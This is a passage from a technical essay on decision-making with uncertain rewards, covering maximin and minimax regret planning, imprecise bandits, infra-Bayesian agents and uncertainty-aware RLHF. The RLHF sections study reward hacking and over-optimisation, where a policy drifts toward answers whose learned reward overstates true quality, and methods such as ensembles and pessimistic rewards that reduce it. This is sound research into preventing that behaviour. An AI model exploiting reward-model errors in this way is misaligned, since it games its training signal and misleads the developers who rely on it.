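$$\min_{r}\sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\,r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a} f(s,a)\,l(s,a)$$

Maximin planning is then ordinary reinforcement learning with the lower ends as rewards, and needs no new algorithm.

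For example, suppose a repaired kettle is worth 6 to 8 points, each week without a kettle subtracts 0 to 1 point, and a postal repair takes three weeks on average. Ignoring discounting, posting the kettle for repair is worth between 6 − 3 × 1 = 3 and 8 − 3 × 0 = 8. If buying a new kettle is worth 4 to 5, a maximin assistant buys one, because the worst case is 4 rather than 3.

### Rewards that depend on the same fact

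The shortcut fails when rewards depend on one another. Suppose an assistant can file a guarantee claim and order a spare part. The claim is worth $r$, which is between 2 and 8 depending on how likely the guarantee is to be valid. The part is useful if the guarantee is invalid, so it is worth 10 − $r$. Doing both is worth exactly 10, but the lower ends add up to 4. An assistant trained on the lower ends would therefore choose any plan with a guaranteed 5 points over this one.

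When rewards are dependent, the assistant may also need to randomise to get the best guaranteed value. If it has time for only one of the two actions, each guarantees 2 points, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected 5. With independent intervals, randomising never raises the guaranteed value, because ordinary planning always has a best policy that doesn't randomise.

If the developer has kept the constraints between the rewards and all of them are linear, linear programming can still find the maximin policy.

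### Minimax regret as a game

Maximin leads the assistant to buy a new kettle even though posting the old one back could be worth up to 4 points more. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2009, plan with minimax regret instead. They describe the problem as a game in which the planner chooses a policy with visit frequencies $f$, and an adversary then chooses a reward function $r$ and a competing policy $g$ to make the planner's loss as large as possible:

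$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \big(r\cdot g-r\cdot f\big)$$

In the kettle example, the largest regret is 5 − 3 = 2 for posting the kettle back and 8 − 4 = 4 for buying a new one. If the assistant posts it back with probability $q$, its largest regret is the greater of 2$q$ and 4(1 − $q$). The best choice is $q$ = 2/3, which reduces the largest regret to about 1.33.

Planners can often solve maximin problems one step at a time. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026), which compares rules for adjusting a patient's treatment over time, adopts maximin partly for this reason. Its uncertainty is independent across situations and actions, but under minimax regret the assessment of each rule depends on the value of every other rule. Regan and Boutilier say that calculating regret step by step would let the adversary set the rewards separately at each step, which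 could overstate the regret.

They use constraint generation, which adds the adversary's possible moves one at a time. For the kettle, the calculation could start from a policy of always buying a new one. The adversary's best reply is to post the kettle back and make posting worth 8 and buying 4, for a regret of 4. The planner records this reply and finds the best policy against it, which is always to post the kettle back. The adversary's best reply is now to buy a new kettle and make buying worth 5 and posting 3. Against both recorded replies, the planner's best policy is to post the kettle back two thirds of the time. The adversary can't cause more than 1.33 points of regret against this policy, so the calculation stops.

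The planner's part of each round is a linear program. The adversary's part is much harder because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every situation, so exact solutions are practical only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values makes the calculation much faster, and in Regan and Boutilier's tests the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%. But the faster method can miss the adversary's best reply, so it may underestimate the policy's worst-case regret.

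*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a similar rule to the choice of training levels. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike its training. An adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the agent's expected regret is highest.

### Which rewards to ask about

When the largest regret is still too high, Regan and Boutilier ask the user whether a particular reward is at least the midpoint of its current interval, so either answer halves the interval.

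One way to choose the question is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. In the example, this is the value of a repaired kettle, and the question is whether it is worth at least 7 points. A second way is to multiply each interval's width by how often the planner's or the adversary's policy collects that reward, and ask about the reward with the largest product. The interval for a week without a kettle is only 1 point wide, but the adversary's postal repair takes three weeks, so the second way leads to asking whether each week lowers the total reward by at least half a point. Either answer reduces the largest regret to 1.11 points or less, while asking about the repaired kettle can leave it at 1.2.

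Regan and Boutilier tested both methods on 20 random problems, each with 10 situations and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. A program that knew the true rewards answered the questions. With the weighted questions, minimax regret planning found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. These questions left 67.8% of the original total interval width unresolved. Asking about the widest interval left only 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly, because many of the questions were about rewards that hardly affected the choice of policy.

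A second test simulated a computing centre that divides resources between two servers as demand changes. The simulation had 90 situations and 10 actions, or 900 combinations. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. When the planner used maximin with the same weighting, its questions covered 68%. In both tests, questions based on regret even produced higher guaranteed values than those based on maximin, except at the very start on the random problems.

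Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the reward is very close to the number in the question. This works when a user finds the two sides equally good, but not when a rater lacks information. A rater who gives "4 to 8" because a receipt is missing would also be unsure whether the score is at least 6, and the method would record a score of about 6. The developer should instead leave that rater's interval unchanged and look for the missing fact.

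*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) adds that minimax regret doesn't limit in advance how many questions are needed to reach a given level of regret. Low regret for one set of policies also doesn't mean that the method has learned the user's utilities accurately. For example, if the shop started lending kettles during repairs, the developer might have to ask again how bad waiting is.

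Users can also comment on the policy itself. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) describes a driver whose navigation system recommends road X because it is shorter, while the driver prefers road Y for its view of a canyon. If the driver says only "take Y", the system starts on Y and switches to X as soon as possible. If the driver also mentions wanting to see the canyon, the system stays on Y until the canyon and then switches.

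In 50 simulations with random problems, questions about rewards reduced the largest regret over the remaining reward set much more than advice did. But advice led to policies with less regret under the user's actual reward function. Advice was more useful when users recommended fewer than 10 actions, each after seeing a revised policy, than when they recommended an average of 17 all at once. However, the simulated users always knew the best action, and a person missing a fact would not.

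### Policies that could be best

Another way to find the adversary's replies is to list them in advance. The list only needs to include non-dominated policies, meaning those that some reward function in the set makes better than every other policy. This condition is close to E-admissibility. In the kettle example, posting and buying are both non-dominated, but a home repair worth 1 to 2 points would not be.

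Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, find the non-dominated policies by dividing the reward set into regions, each with a different best policy. Their algorithm starts from one reward function, calculates the borders of its region, and crosses each border to find the neighbouring policies. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies found, while that of an earlier method by Regan and Boutilier grows more steeply.

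Finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every problem. With $|A|$ actions in each of $|S|$ situations, there can be up to $|A|^{|S|}$ non-dominated policies, though there are typically far fewer. The table gives averages for random problems with five actions. The last two columns are for a faster version that follows random lines through the reward set and stops when its minimax regret is within 1% of the correct value.

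| Situations | Dimensions of the reward set | Non-dominated policies | Policies found by the faster version | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| 32 | 3 | 716.4 | 164.2 | 4.0 |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252.2 | 456.8 | 26.2 |
| 64 | 4 | 10,696.8 | 841.6 | 32.5 |

A problem with 64 situations and five actions has more than $10^{44}$ policies that don't randomise, so narrowing them to about 10,700 is a huge reduction. But adding a fourth dimension to the reward set made the list more than eight times as long. The approach therefore works better when rewards depend on a few unknown weights, such as the relative importance of cost and speed, than when every situation has its own interval.

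*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) studies a finite list of decision processes that may differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards.

### Planning backwards from the end

Ordinary planning is fast because it can work backwards. The planner first finds the best action in each situation at the last step, then uses the results to find the best action at the step before:

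$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

This is Bellman's equation. It relies on the principle of optimality, which is that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever point the plan has reached.

In *Dynamic Programming for Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain*, De Cooman and Troffaes ask which decision rules satisfy this principle when rewards are uncertain but the planner knows exactly what each action leads to. A rule must also ensure that dropping non-optimal plans from the list doesn't change which of the others are optimal.

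Maximin fails the first condition. In the counterexample, the rewards depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a guarantee is valid. After a fixed first step, the planner chooses between two options.

| | Valid | Expired | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Option 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Option 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| First step, then option 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| First step, then option 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

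Maximin chooses option 2 for the whole plan, because it guarantees 0, but chooses option 1 for the second step alone. A planner that works backwards would therefore discard option 2 and choose a plan that could lose a point. This doesn't happen with independent intervals, because the worst cases of the separate steps can all occur together, so their lower ends add up.

Maximality meets both conditions because it compares plans by their differences, so the reward of the shared first step cancels out. The planner keeps both options at the second step, and both complete plans remain. Robust optimality, also called E-admissibility, meets them too, because if a plan is best under some probability distribution, its remainder is best under the same distribution. For both rules, De Cooman and Troffaes derive a version of Bellman's equation that returns a set of plans instead of one.

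Interval dominance also fails. Suppose the first step is again worth 2 or 0, and the options are now worth exactly 0 and −1. When only the options are compared, the rule rejects the second. But the complete plans are worth 0 to 2 and −1 to 1, and these ranges overlap, so the rule keeps both plans.

*Learning and Optimal Control of Imprecise Markov Decision Processes by Dynamic Programming* (Troffaes, 2004) extends the approach to transition probabilities that the planner learns along the way. Suppose a shop has repaired 6 of the last 8 kettles. The imprecise Dirichlet model adds a few imaginary observations to the data without fixing how they turned out. With two imaginary kettles, the probability of a repair is between 6/10 and 8/10. After 60 repairs in 80 attempts, the range narrows to between 60/82 and 62/82 (about 73% to 76%).

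Troffaes proves that planning backwards still works if the uncertainty is about a quantity that the planner's actions can't influence, such as how the imaginary kettles turned out, and if the planner gives every transition a positive lower probability. But the policy has to depend on everything the planner has observed, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a direct implementation is feasible only for small systems.

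### Learning when outcomes are only partly predictable

Troffaes's planner can eventually learn each transition probability, but some uncertainty never goes away because the probabilities change in ways that nobody can model. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learning under these conditions. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options, called arms. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a credal set of outcome distributions. In every round, the learner picks an arm and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's credal set, possibly in response to earlier rounds. The learner knows the reward of each outcome but has to learn the credal sets.

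In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema. The city can learn the expected total number of trips but can't predict how they divide between the two roads. Suppose the average delay is 1 minute on the beach road and 3 minutes on the cinema road. The average delay per trip could then be anything from 1 to 3 minutes. If the city adjusts the lights so that both delays are 2 minutes, the average is 2 minutes however the trips divide.

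Kosoy measures success against the best value that the learner could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets $H(x)$ from the start. After $N$ rounds, the regret is

$$N\max_x\min_{P\in H(x)}\mathbb{E}_P\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r(x_n,y_n)\Big]$$

where $x_n$ is the arm in round $n$, $y_n$ is the outcome, and the adversary makes the second term as small as possible. This is a weaker standard than the best arm in hindsight. A learner can meet it and still miss large gains in a city whose drivers turn out to be predictable.

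Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a list of hypotheses that fit the observations so far. It finds the hypothesis that promises the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow the list. The algorithm is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what the adversary will do under it. If linear equations define the hypotheses, the regret is at most

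$$\tilde O\Big(\tfrac{R}{\sigma}\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N+D_Z^2\,C\Big)$$

$D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of equations that limit the expected outcome, $C$ is the range of the reward, and $R$ and $\sigma$ describe the geometry of the equations. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constant and logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the main term, so the average regret per round halves. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor chooses doses of several drugs for a patient with three symptoms, one of them unpredictable. There are infinitely many combinations of doses, but $D_Z$ is 10 and $D_W$ is 5.

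*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) obtains better bounds with a method that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market odds are the learner's predictions. If a hypothesis is true and the predictions contradict it, its bettor profits on average. The learner sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so the true hypothesis's bettor can't keep profiting and the predictions can't keep contradicting that hypothesis. An additional pessimistic bettor profits if the predictions overestimate the reward.

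For linear bandits, this method reduces the factor $D_Z^2$ in the main term to $D_Z$. It also applies to robust Markov decision processes, in which each action has a credal set over the next situation and reward. With $S$ situations, $A$ actions, and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the regret is at most $\tilde O(H\sqrt{S^3AT})$ if the total reward in an episode stays within a fixed limit. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Halving the average regret per episode takes four times as many episodes under the new bound and eight times as many under the old one. But Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its dependence on $T$.

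### Which problems a computer can solve quickly

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* identifies one case that has a fast algorithm. In this case, the possible arms and the possible outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and linear equations relate each arm to its expected outcomes. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds $T$, and its regret grows roughly with $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate.

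A simpler version of the algorithm plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking whether the outcomes fit its current model, and its regret over $T$ rounds grows with $T^{2/3}$. The better version checks after every round and moves on as soon as the outcomes clearly contradict the model. Over 10,000 rounds, this reduces the regret from about 464 to 100, ignoring other factors. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement using notes the researchers had collected.

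Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list). The simplex result rules out a general fast algorithm for outcomes such as "repaired", "refused" and "charged". The problem is also NP-hard if the arms form a polytope (a shape with flat faces) or if the equations can contain products of arms and outcomes. In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the learner already knows the true hypothesis. The paper also constructs a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard. These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out fast solutions to small or unusually simple problems.

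### An infra-Bayesian agent

The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* handles problems small enough to compute directly. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that evaluates each policy by its lower expectation and has its own rule for updating on evidence. The agent stores a list of evaluators, each of which contains a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. The value of a policy with return $f$ is the lowest result on the list:

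$$\min_{(\lambda,\mu,b)}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b\big)$$

If the agent has probabilities for its hypotheses, it can average their evaluators using those probabilities. Otherwise, it keeps every evaluator on the list and uses the lowest value that any of them gives.

In the coin puzzle adapted from Roger White, an ordinary maximin agent would give up points to avoid looking at the coin, because looking would make it trade a ticket worth 10 points on heads for a certain 4. The offset deals with this problem because the infra-Bayesian update keeps the value the agent would have received if the other side had landed face up.

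If the visible statement is true, the coin has landed heads, so taking the ticket is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the other side would have added 0. If the statement is false, the ticket is worth 0 now, but the other side would have added 0.5 × 10 = 5. Taking the ticket is worth 5 either way. Switching to the certain 4 points is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0 = 2 if the statement is true and 0.5 × 4 + 5 = 7 if it is false, so its lower value is 2. The agent therefore keeps the ticket, as it had planned, and has no reason to avoid looking.

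In the paper's first test of unresolvable uncertainty, one arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change in every round, possibly in response to the agent. The agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4, even if the first arm has paid out more often. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would make the same choice, but one with a different prior might not.

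In the second test, the agent has to learn which of two arms gives points more often. One gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the higher probability also sometimes takes away 1,000 points. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. The Bayesian agents start with an estimate of the probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one.

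| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, estimate 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm gave rewards more often and then avoided it. This protected it in risky worlds but gave it almost the highest possible regret in safe ones. A Bayesian agent with a correct estimate did at least as well in both kinds of world, so the infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage only when the Bayesian agent's estimate is badly wrong.

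Compared with the other arm, each pull of the higher-reward arm loses 9.6 points on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. Avoiding it is therefore better on average if more than 4% of worlds are risky. A developer who is confident that the share is far below this has little reason to use maximin here.

The researchers also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box based on its prediction of the agent's choice. The agent picked the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. This result could matter for assistants whose users anticipate their behaviour, but the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. In all the tests, the agent's actions had no effect on later situations, and the researchers leave planning over several steps to future work. The agent's worst-case regret also grows in proportion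 to the number of rounds.

### When the reward is uncertain too

All these bandit learners and robust decision processes assume a known reward function, while Regan and Boutilier assume known transition probabilities and an unknown reward. An assistant trained on interval ratings may know neither. If all the uncertainties are independent, the two approaches combine easily for planning. Writing $K(s,a)$ for the credal set over the next situation, the planner can work backwards with

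$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[l(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in K(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

A learner that similarly treated the lower end of each rating as an outcome's known reward would value filing the guarantee claim and ordering the part at 4 points instead of 10, because it would ignore how the two scores are related.

Keeping the whole reward set avoids this error but makes planning and learning harder. A policy's value is a sum of visit frequencies times rewards, so when both are uncertain and depend on the same facts, finding the worst case is no longer a linear problem. The learner also can't calculate the reward it has received, which existing algorithms need to rank hypotheses. Bounds on the expected reward may not be enough to replace it. Kosoy reports that simple bandit problems in which each hypothesis is only an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds, and a rater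 who says "at least 4" gives such an inequality.

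## Fine-tuning language models on uncertain rewards

Training a language model involves uncertain rewards but known transitions, because each new word is added to the end of the existing text. Developers can also treat a complete answer as a single action.

Most developers handle uncertainty about rewards indirectly. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 penalise the policy for drifting from the reference policy, while many other safeguards appear in one round of research and disappear in the next. Researchers who estimate the uncertainty usually derive it from the reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, describes four families, none of which starts from a range that a rater reported.

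### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose 16 answers to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring answer is then the one with the largest error, which averages 1.8 points. With 1,000 answers, it averages 3.2 points.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that, apart from any error common to all answers to the prompt, the average overstatement for the best of $K$ answers is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ if large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. This bound may fail when training keeps changing the policy, because the policy can move towards kinds of answers where the errors are larger. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026)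 therefore argues that a reward model must not only predict existing labels well but also be reliable for the answers that optimisation leads to.

### What the spread measures

An ensemble is a group of reward models that differ only in details such as their random starting points. Where they disagree, the training data do not determine what the reward should be. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models had nearly the same accuracy on new data of the same kind. Yet on two of the three tasks, when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, they gave the highest score to different answers more than half the time.

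Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, which complicates comparing scores across reward models. If one reward model scores two answers 2 and 3, and another scores them 7 and 8, the models predict the same choices but appear to disagree by 5 points about each answer. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a training penalty that keeps the total score of each pair near zero. Ratings on a fixed scale don't have this problem.

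A distributional head outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each answer instead of one score. It learns the standard deviation from the variation in human ratings, so this value measures how much people's judgements differ. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) combines three such reward models and uses the differences between their outputs to measure uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. On a standard benchmark, the distributional head scored 0.9 or 1.6 points higher than an ordinary one, depending on the starting model. With a different training method, it scored slightly lower.

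A Bayesian last layer keeps the language model fixed and treats only the final weights as uncertain. If $z$ lists an answer's features, the standard deviation of its reward is

$$u=\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum (z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^{\top}$$

where the sum covers all training comparisons, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ sets the initial uncertainty. (This is the simplified version that *RewardUQ* tests.) Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, and 99 comparisons involve answers that differ by one unit of politeness and nothing else. The standard deviation for one unit of politeness is then 0.1, while for a feature that never varied it is still 1. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds such a layer to a finished reward model, where it covers only about 512 parameters.

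The number of comparisons can also be used to measure uncertainty. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, treat comparisons as votes. Winning 3 of 4 comparisons and winning 75 of 100 both suggest a 75% chance of winning, but under a beta distribution the standard deviation is 0.19 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

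None of these methods would detect the kettle rater's problem. If a hundred raters lack the receipt and all enter 6, the ratings don't vary, nothing in them makes the ensemble's predictions diverge, and the Bayesian layer has plenty of data. Every method predicts 6 with high confidence, although the correct score is either 4 or 8.

### A comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* compares four ways to estimate the uncertainty of a learned reward: an ensemble of small output heads, an ensemble that adjusts all layers through small add-on modules, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian last layer. It tests them on three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (up to 4 billion for the two methods that need the most compute). Each method gives every answer a reward and an interval around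 it. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals do not overlap, which is also the test for interval dominance. Methods rank higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident wrong ones.

The Bayesian layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small heads on one dataset. Both methods take little compute, and both improved greatly when the language model had already been trained to predict preferences. The language model's size and earlier training affected the results more than the choice of method. Gains diminished as the models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

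The confidence test can miss a preference that all ensemble members share, because separate intervals don't record how the two scores are related. The study also trained no policies, so it doesn't show which method best prevents over-optimisation.

### One effective reward

Policy training needs one number per answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to get it from an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula.

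Let $p$ be the distribution of possible rewards for an answer. An adversary may replace it with another distribution $Q$ to lower the expected reward, but pays $\beta$ for each unit of divergence from $p$:

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big)$$

To solve this, define $Q^*(r)=p(r)e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. This distribution shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting it into the divergence shows that the expression in brackets equals

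$$\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\log Z$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$, so the effective reward is

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For large $\beta$, $e^{-r/\beta}$ is close to $1-r/\beta$, and the effective reward approaches the mean. For small $\beta$, the lowest possible reward dominates the expectation, and the effective reward approaches that. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation is $e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, so

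$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Suppose one answer's reward has a mean of 6 and a variance of 1. With $\beta=0.5$, its effective reward is 5. Another answer has an exact reward of 5.5, the reference policy gives both equally often, and the penalty on drift from that policy also has a weight of 0.5. A policy trained on mean rewards then gives the uncertain answer 73% of the time, compared with 27% for a policy trained on effective rewards.

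Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for the adversary and the penalty on drift, so weakening the penalty also increases pessimism about the reward. They note that the two values can differ.

The normal formula can be far off when the distribution has two peaks. If eight members of an ensemble score an answer 8 and two score it 2, the mean is 6.8 and the variance is 5.76.

| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance over $2\beta$ |
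|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.48 | 6.51 |
| 2 | 4.86 | 5.36 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.04 |

In the last row, the normal formula gives a reward below every score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula for small ensembles, because a variance estimated from five members is typically off by about 71%, and estimates of finer details are even less reliable.

Pessimism is an additional assumption. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which instead raises the reward of an uncertain answer, from 6 to 7 in the example. Averaging over the uncertainty may also change nothing, since *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that averaging over a Bayesian last layer gives an ordinary training update. It also calculates the probability that an answer's lead over the average for its prompt has the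 wrong sign. For a lead of 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, that probability is 16%.

### Using the formula with a rater's interval

A rating of "4 to 8" gives a range but no distribution over it. If every distribution on the range is possible, one of them puts all its probability on 4. The lowest effective reward is then 4 for any $\beta$, so the formula just returns the rater's lower bound. A developer who wants a less extreme value has to assume something about the distribution.

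| Assumption added to "4 to 8" | Effective reward with $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 4 or 8, equally likely | 4.35 |
| 4 with probability 25%, 8 with probability 75% | 4.69 |
| Normal, with 95% of the probability inside the range | 4.96 |
| Evenly spread | 5.04 |

Even with the right distribution, the formula can penalise variation that the developer already understands. If 75% of the assistant's users have a valid guarantee, the advice is worth 7 on average, and with thousands of users this average is almost certain, yet the effective reward is only 4.69. It would be better to average over the users first and apply the formula only to what remains unknown, such as an error in the 75% figure. Similarly, subtracting the variance predicted by a distributional head penalises answers on which people disagree, even if the average rating is well established.

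### Training for low regret

The training method in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a set of plausible rewards and needs no distribution within it. The set contains all distributions of reward functions within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the learned reward, which limits how far the rewards may move on average. A policy's value depends only on average rewards. For each prompt, the set therefore reduces to all lists of rewards $s_i$ whose total distance from the learned rewards $r_i$ is at most $\delta$:

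$$\sum_i |s_i-r_i|\le\delta$$

A policy that maximises the worst-case value over this set solves

$$\max_\pi\Big(\sum_i\pi_i r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i\Big)$$

The penalty depends on how concentrated the policy is, but not on which answer it favours. If two answers have learned rewards of 7 and 6, and $\delta$ is 2, the worst-case policy gives each answer half the time, even though the reward model scores the first one higher.

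Regret compares the policy with the best answer under the same rewards. The adversary does most damage by adding the whole budget to a single answer, so the largest regret is

$$\delta+\max_i\,(r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i r_i$$

In the example, this is smallest when the policy gives the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. With a budget of 10, the share falls to 55%. The paper proves that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, even when it gets the distances between them wrong, the regret policy's true value is at least as high as the worst-case policy's.

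The method changes only the rewards used in training. The simplest version adds a bonus of $\delta$ to the answer with the largest $r_i-\delta\pi_i$, which is a high-scoring answer that the policy gives too rarely. Suppose two answers have rewards of 7 and 6, and $\delta=2$. If the policy gives the better answer 90% of the time, the values are 5.2 and 5.8, so the other answer gets the bonus and its reward rises from 6 to 8. Training then moves the policy towards that answer. If the policy gives each answer 50% of the time, the values are 6 and 5, so the better answer gets the bonus. The two values are equal when the policy gives the better answer 75% of the time, and the pushes towards each answer balance there.

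A real policy has too many possible answers to list, so the method samples a group for each prompt. It spreads the bonus smoothly over the group to avoid relying on one noisy maximum. The budget also grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is likely to be less accurate farther away. The rest of the training follows GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the others in its group.

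The researchers tested the method on a policy with half a billion parameters, without a penalty on drift. They measured true quality with a separate "gold" reward model. For each method, the table gives the largest improvement in gold reward over the initial policy and the improvement in the learned reward at that point.

| Method | Gold reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
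| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, an older standard algorithm | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, single bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Even in the best regret version, the learned reward overstated the improvement by 1.10 points, compared with 1.53 for GRPO. The version with a single bonus did worse than plain GRPO, so the benefit depends on how the method is implemented. The researchers used a stronger reward model to choose the initial budget and tune the settings. A developer without one would find it harder to choose the budget or know when to stop training.

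### Whether pessimism reduces over-optimisation

The most favourable evidence comes from Coste and colleagues, who tested ensembles of five reward models and treated a much larger reward model's scores as the truth. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. With those noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the lowest score or penalising variance did not. In policy training, these two pessimistic rules also needed a small penalty on drift from the starting model to prevent over-optimisation completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

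Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller benefits with real human preferences. On a summarisation task, answers selected by a single large reward model beat the initial policy's answers 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. Taking the ensemble's lowest score generally worked less well than the other rules they tested for combining scores.

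*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic. The method lowers the scores of the answers it scores highest as far as possible, relative to those of a reference policy's answers, while still fitting the raters' comparisons. This is close to maximin over the reward set. Summaries selected using the adjusted model beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. Policies trained on this model without a penalty on drift moved far from the reference policy and generally performed at least as well as those of leading methods.

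Pessimism can therefore help, but how much depends heavily on the test. In the Wasserstein experiments, both ensemble methods did worse than GRPO with a single reward model.

### Where it fails

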